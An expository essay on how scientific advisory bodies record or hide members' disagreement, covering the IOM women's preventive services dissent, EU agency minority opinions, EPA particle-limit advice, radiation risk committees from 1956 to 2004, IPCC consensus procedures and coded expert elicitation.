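If a $50 test cuts the risk of a $10,000 hospital stay from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it saves $100 in hospital bills on average, which is more than its price. But making it free can still raise an insurer's costs. If 80 of 100 women already pay for the test themselves, and removing the charge persuades ten more to have it, the insurer pays $4,500 for 90 tests and avoids only $1,000 in hospital bills. So a coverage decision also depends on how many people would use the service without the subsidy. Lo Sasso acknowledged in a footnote that the law barred the committee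 from considering cost.

The chair and the other 14 members signed a one-paragraph reply. They said that the committee had agreed at its first meeting to leave costs out and not to copy the review methods of other bodies, and that the department could consider costs later. They added that the dissent contained inaccurate statements about the committee's process, and that no other member thought the recommendations lacked sound evidence.

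The reply deals well with cost but not with the stronger objection, because it doesn't explain how the committee weighed its four categories. It also doesn't identify the inaccurate statements. Under the Academies' rules, a dissent may not contain inaccuracies, and the review chair settles disputes about its content. Readers can't tell whether the chair saw no problem or the two sides never resolved the dispute. The reply does at least establish that the split was fifteen to one, which a dissent alone can't do.

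Lo Sasso's statement is a signed dissent rather than a minority report because he did not assess the eight services individually or offer a different list. The disagreement was mostly about whether to act on incomplete evidence or wait, which is partly a policy question. An official who was willing to act could accept everything he said about the speed of the review and still follow the majority.

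The department adopted all eight recommendations on 1 August 2011, less than two weeks after the report came out, and new plans had to start covering the services a year later. The dissent had received some attention by then, including in the Wall Street Journal's *Why one IOM committee member dissented on women's health report* (2011), which appeared within two days of the release. The long legal fight over contraception that followed was mainly about employers' religious objections and had little to do with the quality of the evidence.

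### European divergent and minority opinions

At the Academies, members who disagree decide whether to write a dissent, whereas in the European Union, each agency's founding law requires the experts' opinion to disclose any disagreement among them.

Regulation 726/2004 requires the European Medicines Agency's scientific committees to try to reach consensus. If they fail, the opinion must give the majority's position and the "divergent positions", with the grounds for each. On the main committee for human medicines, whose members come from the national regulators, those who disagree normally sign a short joint statement, which the agency publishes with its assessment of the drug. The European Commission, which makes the final decision, therefore receives the objections as part of the advice.

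Under a 2002 law, the European Food Safety Authority's panels decide by majority, and "minority opinions shall be recorded". The law also requires the authority to publish them.

One such opinion concerned bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings. In 2010 a panel reviewed new studies and kept the safe daily intake at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member agreed that the studies weren't good enough to set a new limit, but she thought they raised enough doubt about lower doses for the panel to call the existing limit temporary. In 2015 the authority cut the limit to 4 micrograms and labelled it temporary. In 2023 it cut the limit again, to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. At the end of 2024 the EU banned the chemical from most materials that touch food.

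New studies came out after 2010, so the panel might well have changed its mind without the dissent. People are also more likely to remember dissenters who turned out to be right than those who were wrong, so this case may not be typical. Still, officials could see from the minority opinion in 2010 which conclusion was the most likely to change, and why.

### Fine particles, 2019 and 2022

A minority view can also give an official more room to choose. The clearest example is the US limit on fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across that people breathe deep into their lungs. The EPA sets the limit with advice from the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. Under the Clean Air Act, if the agency's proposal differs in an important way from the committee's advice, the agency has to explain why. When the committee splits, the agency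 can side with either group and still say it has followed scientific advice.

The committee publishes its advice as a letter that refers to "some members" or "the minority", and attaches the members' individual comments under their names. Readers can usually work out who held which view, but only by reading the attachments.

In 2019 the EPA's annual limit for particles was 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Some committee members thought the evidence did not justify changing it. Others pointed to recent studies linking particles to illness and death at levels below 12, and concluded that the limit might not protect the public. The EPA had dismissed a larger panel of particle specialists the year before, but its former members met on their own and recommended a limit between 8 and 10. In December 2020 the agency kept the limit at 12, and it could cite some of its official advisers in support.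 If the committee had been united in calling for a lower limit, the agency would have had to defend its decision against all of them.

A new administration replaced the committee and reopened the question. In March 2022 all the members agreed that 12 was too high, but they differed on how far to go:

| | Majority | Minority | EPA's decision in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | 8 to 10 | 10 to 11 | 9 |
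| 24-hour limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | 25 to 30 | Keep 35 | 35 |

The majority recommended that the EPA set the annual limit between 8 and 10, and the minority's advice extended the range to 11. In 2023 the agency invited public comment on values from 8 to 11. It finally chose 9, the middle of the majority's range. The agency sided with the minority on the 24-hour limit, which is meant to catch short spells of heavy pollution, and left it unchanged.

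The same agency thus used a split committee to justify keeping one limit under one administration and a different limit under the next. This doesn't make it wrong to publish minority views, since the experts did disagree both times. But the word "some" in the 2019 letter made the two camps sound equal, regardless of how many members each had.

In November 2025 the EPA, under a third administration, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the annual limit of 9, arguing that the agency had not carried out the full review the law requires. Striking it down would restore the limit of 12, which some of the 2019 advisers had defended and all of the 2022 advisers had considered too high.

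## What happened when radiation committees hid or published their disagreements?

Large doses of radiation are known to cause cancer and damage genes. The harm from small doses is much harder to judge, because any extra cancers or birth defects are too few to distinguish from those that would have occurred anyway. Committees therefore estimate this harm from the effects of larger doses or from animal experiments, and their members have often disagreed about how.

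Three of these committees treated dissent differently. In 1956 a genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences published a figure that its members seemed to agree on, without disclosing how much they had disagreed. In 1980 another committee of the same academy printed two opposed dissents. A British committee left its minority's statement out of its 2004 report, and the dissenters published it themselves.

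### The geneticists' estimates, 1956

In the mid-1950s the United States was testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and people worried about the radioactive dust that fell to earth. The National Academy of Sciences set up several committees to study the effects of radiation. The genetics committee had 16 members, 12 of them geneticists. The best known was Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for showing that X-rays cause mutations, or lasting changes in genes.

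The geneticists agreed that any dose of radiation causes some mutations, that nearly all of these are harmful, and that the damage builds up in proportion to the total dose. Transcripts of their meetings show no debate on these points. They disagreed about how to express the resulting harm. According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, panel member James Crow recalled in 1987 that the main dispute was over an argument of Muller's. Muller wanted to count every mutation, because a harmful one stays in the population until it makes some descendant die early or have fewer children. Many of his colleagues thought it misleading to measure human welfare by reproductive success. Muller saw the difficulty but knew of no other way to estimate the total damage.

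The panel compromised by publishing both kinds of estimate. For the first, it started from the 2 million children in every 100 million who had a clear defect of simple genetic origin. It then asked how much radiation would double the natural mutation rate, and so eventually double the number of defects. Its figures imply a "doubling dose" of 40 roentgens, the unit of exposure then in use. Suppose that every generation received an extra 10 roentgens, a little over twice what people get from natural sources in 30 years. The number of extra cases per 100 million births would eventually reach

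(10 / 40) × 2,000,000 = 500,000.

But the panel printed outer limits of 5 and 150 roentgens for the doubling dose. Using those limits in the same formula gives between about 130,000 and 4 million cases. The panel calculated the number of cases only for the middle of the range.

The second estimate used Muller's way of counting to work out how many mutant genes the next generation would inherit as a result of everyone in the United States receiving a single dose of 10 roentgens. The panel reported that six of its geneticists had made this calculation. Four had best estimates very close to 5 million, and the other two were within a factor of two of that figure. The six thought the true number could be about ten times higher or lower, giving a range of 500,000 to 50 million.

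The panel left out three of its members' estimates, according to members' letters that a critic of the panel later collected from archives. Warren Weaver, the chairman, put the question to all 12 geneticists because he thought the public would have more confidence in the report if they reached similar answers independently. Three refused because they thought any figure would mislead people. The other nine sent in estimates, but both the estimates and the methods behind them varied widely. In March 1956 Crow, who compiled the answers, warned Weaver that the ranges were so wide that readers would "not have any confidence in them at all". The panel published six of the nine estimates and told readers that six geneticists had considered the problem.

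The critic who collected these letters accuses the panel of scientific misconduct, so his account of its motives should be read with caution. Even if the panel acted in good faith, leaving out three estimates defeated the purpose of Weaver's exercise. Agreement among independent experts is evidence only if readers see all the answers, since anyone can make numbers agree by dropping the ones that don't fit.

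The panel disclosed part of the dispute. It admitted that "certain geneticists" did not find this kind of estimate meaningful, and that it required too many assumptions. Because the disagreement was unattributed, readers couldn't tell who had refused, nor could they tell that the published figures came from only half of the panel's geneticists. One of the three who refused was James Neel, who led the study of children born to survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Few people knew more about the effects of radiation on human heredity, so his refusal would have meant more to an informed reader than a refusal by a specialist in fruit flies.

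### Why the panel kept quiet

The historian of science John Beatty examined the panel's deliberations in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). He is interested in positions that experts "jointly accept", whether or not each of them believes them. A joint statement of this kind isn't dishonest if readers know that it may not reflect each expert's own view. But readers who can't check the genetics will usually treat it as evidence of what each expert thinks.

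Dellsén's *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* summarizes Beatty's study as finding that the panel withheld how much its members disagreed about the uncertainty and about how to calculate the harm. The panel apparently feared losing its authority on the questions it had been asked to answer. The public was therefore supposed to trust the panel's figures because of an agreement among the experts that did not exist.

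Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes Beatty on several possible motives for masking disagreement. Experts may think the public is better off hearing one voice, as children supposedly are when their parents settle their differences in private. They may also want to protect their own standing, because people who watch experts contradict each other may doubt that any of them is competent. Experts who can't point to a record of good advice have more to lose from open disagreement. This was probably true of geneticists in 1956, who had little experience advising the government on radiation.

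Their fear may have been misplaced. Dellsén argues that visible disagreement can give outsiders a reason to trust what the same experts do agree on. A group with low standards tends to agree about everything, so disputes on related questions suggest that the experts don't agree too easily. If Dellsén is right, printing all nine estimates and the three refusals would have given readers more reason to believe the geneticists' unanimous statement that no dose was harmless.

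Dellsén makes clear that the argument assumes experts are more likely to disagree about the side questions when their shared view is justified than when it isn't. That is doubtful for this panel, because its members argued hard about the size of the harm but took proportionality for granted. Their willingness to argue about the size of the harm is little evidence of how carefully they had examined proportionality.

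Later evidence has not shown whose estimate was best. *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*, a 2025 review, reports no discernible excess of hereditary disease among the survivors' children. That counts against the most alarming estimates, but Muller had predicted that such a study could not detect the effect.

The secrecy gave the panel's opponents an argument against it much later. In 2015 several critics asked the journal *Science*, which had published the panel's summary, to retract it as fraudulent. Their main target was the claim that harm is proportional to dose. The panel's members had agreed on that claim all along, but they had hidden a disagreement about how large the harm was, and this gave critics a reason to distrust the claim as well.

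### Two dissents in one report, 1980

The panel was concerned with heredity, but the argument about low doses soon extended to cancer. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996), the congressional committee on atomic energy slowly came to accept during the 1960s that risk is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold. In the late 1970s the academy's Committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation (BEIR) was preparing its third report, BEIR III, for the EPA. The committee's members had data on people exposed to high doses, such as the bomb survivors, but could not agree on the shape of the curve for estimating risk at low doses.

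If R is the number of extra cancer deaths and D is the dose, the candidates were

- linear: R = aD
- quadratic: R = bD²
- linear-quadratic: R = aD + bD²

where a and b are constants that each model sets to fit the data. The linear curve makes sense if a single hit by radiation can start a cancer, because twice the dose means twice as many hits. The quadratic curve makes sense if a cell needs two separate hits, since the chance of two rises with the square of the dose. The linear-quadratic curve allows for both.

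Suppose that 100,000 people each receive a dose of 1 gray, the modern unit, and that 1,000 of them die of cancer as a result. All three curves can fit this result exactly. For the linear-quadratic curve, assume that its two terms contribute equally at that dose. The curves then predict the following numbers of extra deaths:

| Dose (grays) | Linear (1,000D) | Linear-quadratic (500D + 500D²) | Quadratic (1,000D²) |
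|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 55 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |

At 0.01 gray, roughly the dose from a CT scan, the linear curve predicts a hundred times as many deaths as the quadratic one. Counting deaths would not show which curve is right. If about 20,000 of the 100,000 people would die of cancer anyway, chance alone would often change that number by more than 100.

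Edward Radford, the committee's chairman, favoured the linear curve, while Harald Rossi, a radiation physicist, favoured the quadratic one. When the academy presented the report to the press in 1979, Radford gave the committee's findings and Rossi countered with a minority report that put the risk much lower. Rossi claimed that a growing number of members supported him. The academy held the report back, and a smaller group of members rewrote the section on cancer.

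The final version came out the following year as *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980). According to the covering letter to the EPA's administrator, many members thought the linear-quadratic curve fitted the data best, while others preferred one of the alternatives, but the committee as a whole considered the treatment of each view fair. Rossi, who had dissented earlier, and Radford, who had not, could not endorse the report. It included statements from both, and Radford's took up nearly 30 pages. A third member, Edward Webster, added his own comments on the issues that had divided the committee.

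The delay was a drawback, but an official who read this report was much better informed than one who read the 1956 report. He could see how widely expert opinion ranged and which assumption caused the disagreement. Because Radford's name was on the dissent, the official could also see that the committee had ended up rejecting its own chairman's position, which the arguments alone would not have shown.

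But printing the two dissents side by side made the committee's risk estimate look like a sensible middle course, because one dissenter thought it too low and the other thought it too high. Criticism from both sides did not make the estimate more likely to be right. The letter also did not give the number of members in each camp, so readers could not tell whether Radford and Rossi had equal support.

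New evidence later weakened the case for the quadratic curve. That case depended partly on how much of the cancer in Hiroshima came from neutrons, a type of radiation that does more damage per unit of dose than gamma rays. If neutrons caused much of it, gamma rays must be less dangerous at low doses than the total number of cancers suggested. In 1986 American and Japanese scientists finished recalculating the survivors' doses and found far fewer neutrons in Hiroshima than researchers had assumed.

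The National Academies' *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiations* (1998) reported that most laboratory measurements still followed a curve, but that there was no apparent departure from a straight line at low to moderate doses. BEIR VII, the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006), used a linear model for solid tumours and a linear-quadratic model for leukaemia.

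Radford's position prevailed for most cancers and the 1980 majority's for leukaemia, while Rossi's quadratic curve lost support. This is the official view, but it is still disputed. The critics who wanted *Science* to retract the 1956 summary also objected to the linear model in current regulation, and one of them had petitioned the US nuclear regulator to abandon it.

### A minority report published elsewhere, 2004

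The British dispute was about internal emitters, which are radioactive substances that people breathe in or swallow. The usual way to estimate their risk is to average the energy they release over a whole organ. Whether this is safe depends partly on the shape of the same curve. Suppose that a speck of radioactive material gives all its energy to a thousandth of an organ's cells. Those cells receive 1,000 times the average dose. If risk is linear, each of them is 1,000 times as likely to become cancerous, but there are only a thousandth as many of them, so the organ's total risk is the same as if the dose had been spread evenly. If risk is quadratic, each cell is a million times as likely to become cancerous, and the total risk is 1,000 times higher. (In reality a very large dose may simply kill the cells, which then can't cause cancer.)

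Michael Meacher, the environment minister, set up the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) in 2001. He wanted to bring the opposing sides together, so the committee's 12 members included campaigners as well as scientists from universities, the nuclear industry and the government's radiation protection board. The majority concluded that the dose from some internal emitters was uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Chris Busby and Richard Bramhall, who belonged to a group that campaigned against low-level radiation, thought the accepted risk estimates could be a hundred or more times too low.

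The committee did not print the dissenters' statement in its report, reportedly because of legal advice that all the members could be liable if the statement was inaccurate or defamatory. The dissenters regarded this as suppression. A disclaimer or an independent review, like the one a dissent gets at the US academies, might have dealt with the legal risk while keeping the statement in the report.

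Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman (2004) published the dissent that August as *CERRIE Minority Report 2004*, about two months before the main report. Paul Dorfman had worked for the committee's secretariat. Meacher, the politician who had created the committee, had left the government the year before. He wrote the foreword and said he was "deeply disappointed that it has proved necessary" to publish separately. Keeping the statement out of the official report therefore gave the dissenters a grievance, and Meacher publicly took their side.

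CERRIE's minority report did not persuade the government's standing advisers on radiation and health, who reviewed the committee's work the same year and largely supported the majority. Neither British nor international limits are based on the minority's much higher risk estimates. Readers who wanted to judge for themselves had to compare two separate documents. The dissenters could also publish without answering any reviewer's objections, which made it easier for other scientists to dismiss what they wrote.

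### How far the cases can be compared

The three committees faced different problems, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that BEIR III did best because it was the most open. The 1956 panel was estimating hereditary damage with almost no human data. BEIR III had to choose between three curves that its members could write down and test, and that kind of disagreement is much easier to publish. CERRIE's members disagreed about whether the accepted methods worked at all, and some of them had spent years campaigning on opposite sides.

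The politics also differed. In 1956 the government was defending its weapons tests. The 1979 press conference came only weeks after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, when any statement about low doses was bound to attract attention. By 2004 the nuclear debate in Britain was less urgent, but the committee's own minister had come to criticize how the committee ended.

Nobody measured what the public thought of these reports before and after learning about the disagreements, so it is impossible to say whether the 1956 panel would have lost authority by publishing all its estimates, or whether BEIR III lost any by printing its dissents. The cases also can't show how often hiding disagreements causes trouble, because these are famous disputes, and nobody writes histories of committees that left out a minor objection without consequences.

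The cases do support the narrower conclusion that leaving a disagreement out of a report doesn't ensure it stays hidden. Both committees that kept dissent out of their reports had it become public anyway. At CERRIE, this happened even before the main report came out, because the dissenters wanted to be heard. The geneticists' disagreement took decades to emerge, because those who had refused to give estimates didn't protest publicly and the evidence stayed in their letters. By the time a disagreement comes out, the committee may no longer exist to explain it.

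The value of naming people also varied. Neel's and Radford's names would have helped readers judge the evidence, because Neel had studied the survivors' children and Radford had led the committee. Busby's and Bramhall's names mainly identified them as campaigners. That was worth knowing, but it also gave people an excuse to ignore whether averaging over an organ is safe, even though the answer doesn't depend on who raises the question.

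## How does the IPCC report disagreement without naming those who disagree?

The IPCC publishes consensus reports on climate change without minority statements, but its rules require the scientists who write a report and the governments that approve it to explain serious disagreements. The rules don't require anyone to count or name the people on each side.

### What the rules require

Under Principle 10 of the IPCC's governing principles, governments must explain differing views when consensus fails and record them on request. Disagreements about science go into the scientific document, and those about policy or procedure go into the report of the session, the official record of the meeting.

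The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) sets out the scientists' duties. A small team of lead authors writes each chapter and must record any view that is scientifically valid but "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view". Each chapter has two to four review editors, who write none of the text but check that the lead authors deal properly with outside comments. If significant scientific differences remain at the end, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them.

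These rules leave the majority with a lot of control. The lead authors decide which rival views are valid enough to mention and how to describe them. A scientist who loses an argument within a chapter team has no right to add her own statement, unlike dissenting members of US National Academies committees, who have done so. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a study of how the IPCC reaches agreement, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) write that the procedures allow "minority reports" on the summaries but that governments rarely use the option. "Minority report" is a slightly generous term, because a view can be recorded without a signature or findings of its own.

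Principle 10 is still in force. According to an IPCC background paper (2026), the principles have been amended only once since 1998, apart from editorial changes. That amendment, in 2013, concerned meetings held by electronic means. Governments discussed a new review in March 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which covers UN environmental talks, reported general agreement that the rules were working well, with suggestions for small changes. According to the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026), the governments then left the review to future sessions.

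### From chapter draft to approved summary

A chapter team may include some experts who expect Antarctic glaciers to speed up sharply this century and others who don't. This mix may be deliberate. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected leaders of each working group aim for a range of views when choosing among them.

In the first draft, the authors should set out both positions and the arguments for them if each has significant scientific support. Outside experts then normally get eight weeks to comment. A revised draft goes back to the experts and also to governments, each of which sends a single set of comments. The authors then write the final draft, and the review editors submit a written report on the review.

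The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The IPCC (2011) considered whether reviewers should be anonymous and left the question open in its rules, although the heads of its three working groups wanted named reviews for the assessment then under way. A patient reader can therefore sometimes find out who objected to a particular paragraph. This is a form of named dissent, but few officials will look for it, since the 2021 report on the physical science alone drew about 78,000 comments.

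Governments "accept" the chapters of an IPCC report without discussing each line, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. They go line by line through the summary for policymakers, the short document that most officials read, before they "approve" it. The IPCC expects governments to consult the chapters' coordinating authors so that the summary stays consistent with the science. The authors may then have to adjust a chapter to match the summary, but they can't make other changes of substance.

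The fullest account of the dispute over the glaciers would therefore be in the chapter. The summary might give it one sentence, and any government could object to that sentence. Once a working group has approved a summary, the full Panel can't change it and can only note substantial disagreements when it accepts the report.

The summary can differ from the chapter. For the 1995 assessment, economists estimating the costs of climate change valued a life in a rich country at about $1.5 million and one in a poor country at about $150,000, because people in poor countries can pay less to avoid risks. Developing countries objected. The summary stated that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries, but the chapter kept its figures. The summary did not mention that some governments had objected to the chapter. It is hard to say whether the disagreement was about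 policy or about science, and only scientific disagreements belong in the report under Principle 10.

If someone reports a factual error after publication and the people responsible can't agree on a correction, the IPCC's chair signs a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and leaves it to be resolved in a later assessment. Critics can't use this procedure for differences of opinion.

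### Governments' objections are easier to trace

The IPCC holds its plenary meetings in private so that participants can speak freely, according to The Scientist's *Inside the IPCC*. Outsiders can still often learn what each country wanted, because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports countries' positions and the IPCC sometimes publishes them itself.

At the March 2026 session, 19 delegations submitted proposals about the rules, and a paper by the IPCC (2026) listed them by country. India said that without consensus among governments there can be no approval and no report, and it wanted the IPCC to record disagreements. Saudi Arabia saw no gap in the procedures and thought discussions should continue or be postponed when there was no consensus. The United Kingdom wanted to formalise voting on procedural questions. Şiir Kılkış, a member of the IPCC's Bureau, had earlier called the lack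 of a plan for a failed approval session "a void" in the rules.

India's position is hard to reconcile with Principle 10. If a failure to agree always meant that there was no report, governments would have no scientific document in which to record their differing views. India also asked the IPCC to affirm explicitly that it takes all decisions by consensus, which suggests that this isn't explicit in the present text. In practice, when a country treats its objection as a veto, the others have a strong reason to soften the sentence until nobody opposes it, because printing the original with the objection attached would risk losing the whole report. This probably helps explain why formal records of differing views are rare.

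The official record can also be slow to appear. In March 2026 the governments put off approving the reports of their previous three sessions, the earliest of which was in 2024.

That October, governments failed for the sixth time since 2024 to agree on when to publish the next assessment, and the chair suspended the session. Eight countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, supported publishing two of the three main reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). That would be too late for the UN's 2028 review of progress on climate change. It is therefore easier for an outsider to identify the governments in this dispute than the scientists who disagree about an ice sheet.

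### What "low agreement" leaves out

The IPCC expresses most scientific disagreement through standard phrases. Under guidance in place since 2010, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. On a separate scale for probability, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent.

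An IPCC-style report on the cleaning solvent from the earlier example might read: *Workplace exposure causes kidney disease (medium evidence, low agreement).* An official would learn that specialists disagree and that new research could change the conclusion. But the label would be the same whether the experts had split seven to three or five to five. It also wouldn't name the doubters or show whether they shared one objection or had several unrelated ones, though the surrounding text might give their reasons.

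Under the IPCC's procedures, the agreement rating describes the level of agreement in the published literature, not among the people who wrote the report. A chapter's authors may all agree that the literature is divided, so a rating of "low agreement" doesn't mean that they disagree with each other. They may also disagree about how to read studies that mostly agree, and the scale has no term for that. Publishing each author's judgement under a code number would show some of this disagreement.

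One example is the argument over whether rapid Arctic warming affects the weather further south. Some researchers see signs in weather records that the loss of sea ice makes winters in Europe, Asia and North America more erratic, but many climate model experiments show only a weak effect. De Pryck and Hulme list this among the questions on which the 2021 report expressed low confidence. That rating is a sensible reason not to base a policy on the claim, but an official can't learn from it that the disagreement is partly over whether to trust the records or the models.

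Readers can also easily mistake "low confidence" for "unlikely". It means the authors don't have a good basis for judging, so the outcome could be quite probable. The difference matters most when the outcome would be very harmful, as with the ice sheets.

### Sea-level rise in 2007 and 2021

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice mainly through surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea. By the early 2000s, scientists could model surface melting fairly well, but satellites had begun to show some glaciers speeding up in ways that the models couldn't reproduce.

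The 2007 report therefore left rapid changes in ice flow out of its main projections. Across six emissions scenarios, it projected that sea level would be 18 to 59 centimetres higher in the 2090s than in 1980–1999. The summary disclosed the omission and added that the upper ends of the ranges would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in line with temperature. Larger rises were also possible, but the summary gave no figure for them. The previous report, in 2001, had projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, so someone who compared only the headline ranges would have thought that the worst case had improved.

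Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who had worked on another part of the 2007 assessment, criticised this the same year. In "The Limits of Consensus", he and three colleagues argued that the search for consensus drew attention to the expected outcome and away from less likely but more damaging ones. They wrote that agreement had mattered when governments still needed convincing that humans were warming the planet, but that it was now "no longer as critical to governments as a full exploration of uncertainty", a passage De Pryck and Hulme quote. James Hansen, then at NASA, thought that scientists' reticence had made the projections troublingly conservative.

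The pressure to agree was only one of the causes. In a 2012 study, Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer found that new observations had undermined the earlier view that the West Antarctic ice sheet would stay stable this century. They also blamed the way the IPCC had selected authors and organised their work. The IPCC had no model it trusted for the 2007 report, so it could reasonably refuse to invent a number. But an engineer designing a sea wall has to assume some number, and may end up treating the missing risk as zero. De Pryck and Hulme suggest that expert elicitation would have helped, since the IPCC could have printed the spread of specialists' estimates without waiting for them to agree.

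The 2021 report handled the same uncertainty differently. Its main ranges included changes in ice flow that could be projected with at least medium confidence, and it gave a separate figure for processes that were less well understood.

| | 2007 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main range under the highest emissions | 26 to 59 cm by the 2090s | 63 to 101 cm by 2100 |
| Starting point | 1980–1999 | 1995–2014 |
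| Rapid changes in ice flow | Left out of the range | Included where confidence was at least medium |
| Worse outcomes | Possible, but no upper figure | Close to 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" (low confidence) |

The two main ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the emissions scenarios differ and the ranges cover different probabilities. The more important change is in the last row, which now gives engineers a figure for a very bad case, with a warning that the evidence for it is weak.

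One of the poorly understood processes is the collapse of tall ice cliffs under their own weight, which could make Antarctica lose ice much faster. Specialists disagree about whether this would happen on a large scale. To estimate how bad things could get, the IPCC's 2021 report used a model that includes cliff collapse and a published study that collected estimates from ice-sheet experts. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had wanted the IPCC to explore extreme outcomes more fully, and it did so here without a vote or a signed dissent.

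Readers still can't tell from the summary how many specialists expect the cliffs to collapse, or who they are. Another ice scientist could work out the main camps from the authors' names on the studies the chapter cites. Officials would find that difficult, but to plan a sea wall, they mostly need to know how high the water might rise and why.

### Does the IPCC's authority depend on consensus?

De Pryck and Hulme argue that the IPCC has always based its claim to authority on consensus. In the foreword to the first report in 1990, John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on climate science, acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". He didn't identify the opinions or the people who held them. He then called the report an authoritative statement of what the world's climate scientists thought, on the grounds that its authors and reviewers largely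 agreed. In 2007 the IPCC promoted its forthcoming report by advertising more than 2,500 reviewers and 450 lead authors.

This makes the report easy for opponents to attack, because if good science always ends in agreement, a single credible dissenter is enough to cast doubt on all of it. De Pryck and Hulme point out that many of the IPCC's critics share that premise with its defenders.

Competent researchers can disagree even when they start from the same evidence. In a 2018 experiment, 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The IPCC's authors have more room to disagree, because they have to weigh thousands of studies that use different methods.

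A better defence of the IPCC's practice is that governments find it hard to dismiss a text they have approved. Its reports have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, and they carry weight partly because every member state approves them, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). A shared text also gives negotiators a common starting point. For many years they relied on the IPCC's estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. A signed dissent could give a reluctant government something else to cite, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency could cite some of its own advisers when it kept its limit on fine particles in 2020.

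De Pryck and Hulme accept that the IPCC has brought order to the subject, but they expect informal consensus to work less well as the IPCC deals more with policy, where people disagree about values as well as facts. They think that voting, expert elicitation and minority reports may be the only way for the IPCC to remain authoritative. They discuss the argument that courts and parliaments keep their authority despite split decisions. The comparison has a weakness, because the losing side in court has to obey the ruling, whereas no government has to act on an IPCC report.

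The case for voting also depends on who votes. A vote among a chapter's authors would show how opinion divides among people who know the evidence. A vote among governments at an approval session would stop one country from weakening a sentence, but would also let a majority of countries rewrite a sentence that the authors supported. Elicitation avoids this problem because only the experts take part. It also addresses critics' main complaint about the 2007 report, which was that it omitted a number, not that it left dissenters unnamed.

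## Can a report show every expert's view without saying whose it is?

A report can show every expert's view anonymously by publishing each one under a code and keeping the list that matches codes to names private. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia does roughly this with its survey of economic forecasters. The bank thanks most of the forecasters by name, but its public data identify them only by number.

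Coded opinions like these usually come from expert elicitation, because answers can be compared only if everyone answers the same question in the same form. Coded opinions show how far apart the experts are and how many hold each view, which an IPCC label such as "low agreement" does not.

### Sixteen climate scientists, 1995

In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published an influential early example, *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*. They interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists individually. One of the main questions was how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The IPCC's estimate at the time was 1.5 to 4.5°C. Each scientist gave a range of possible values and said how likely the answer was to fall in different parts of it.

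Morgan and Keith named the 16 experts but numbered their answers in a shuffled order. Their chart has one row per expert, with a line for the full range and a box for the middle half of the probability. Most of the ranges were wide, and they overlapped with each other and with the IPCC's. Expert 5 was the exception, with a narrow range close to zero.

A committee looking for consensus might have left out Expert 5's view or reduced it to a phrase about differing opinions. Expert 5's answer would have slightly lowered an average of all 16, but readers wouldn't have known why. The chart shows that one of the 16 experts holds this view and was much more certain than the others. That doesn't mean the view has a one-in-sixteen chance of being right, because Morgan and Keith did not choose the experts at random and experts can share the same mistake.

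According to CCSP (2008), a draft US government review, interviewing experts separately can also bring out the range of their judgement without the social pressures that may keep extreme views out of a group discussion. Separate interviews can reveal agreement too. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 climate scientists face to face, and all of them named the response of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. That is useful to anyone deciding what research to fund.

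Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers expert elicitation a valuable addition to other evidence, but in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* he warns against using it as a cheap substitute for research. Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, point out that the standard procedures assume that probabilities can express what an expert knows. Some experts don't accept that assumption, and a chart like Morgan and Keith's would leave out James Neel, who refused to give the 1956 genetics panel a figure. A report that uses coded opinions should therefore also give the number of experts who declined to answer and their reasons.

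### Cooke's publication rules

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a more formal method called structured expert judgement. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), he says nuclear studies in the 1990s led to a European Union guide to the procedure.

Before using the experts' answers, the analysts test the experts on questions from their own field whose true answers are known or soon will be. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions, each with a range she thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 18 of the ranges will contain it. If only ten do, she is overconfident. Very wide ranges would usually contain the true value, so the method also rewards narrow ones. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe how analysts can then give the better performers more weight and compare the result with a simple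 average.

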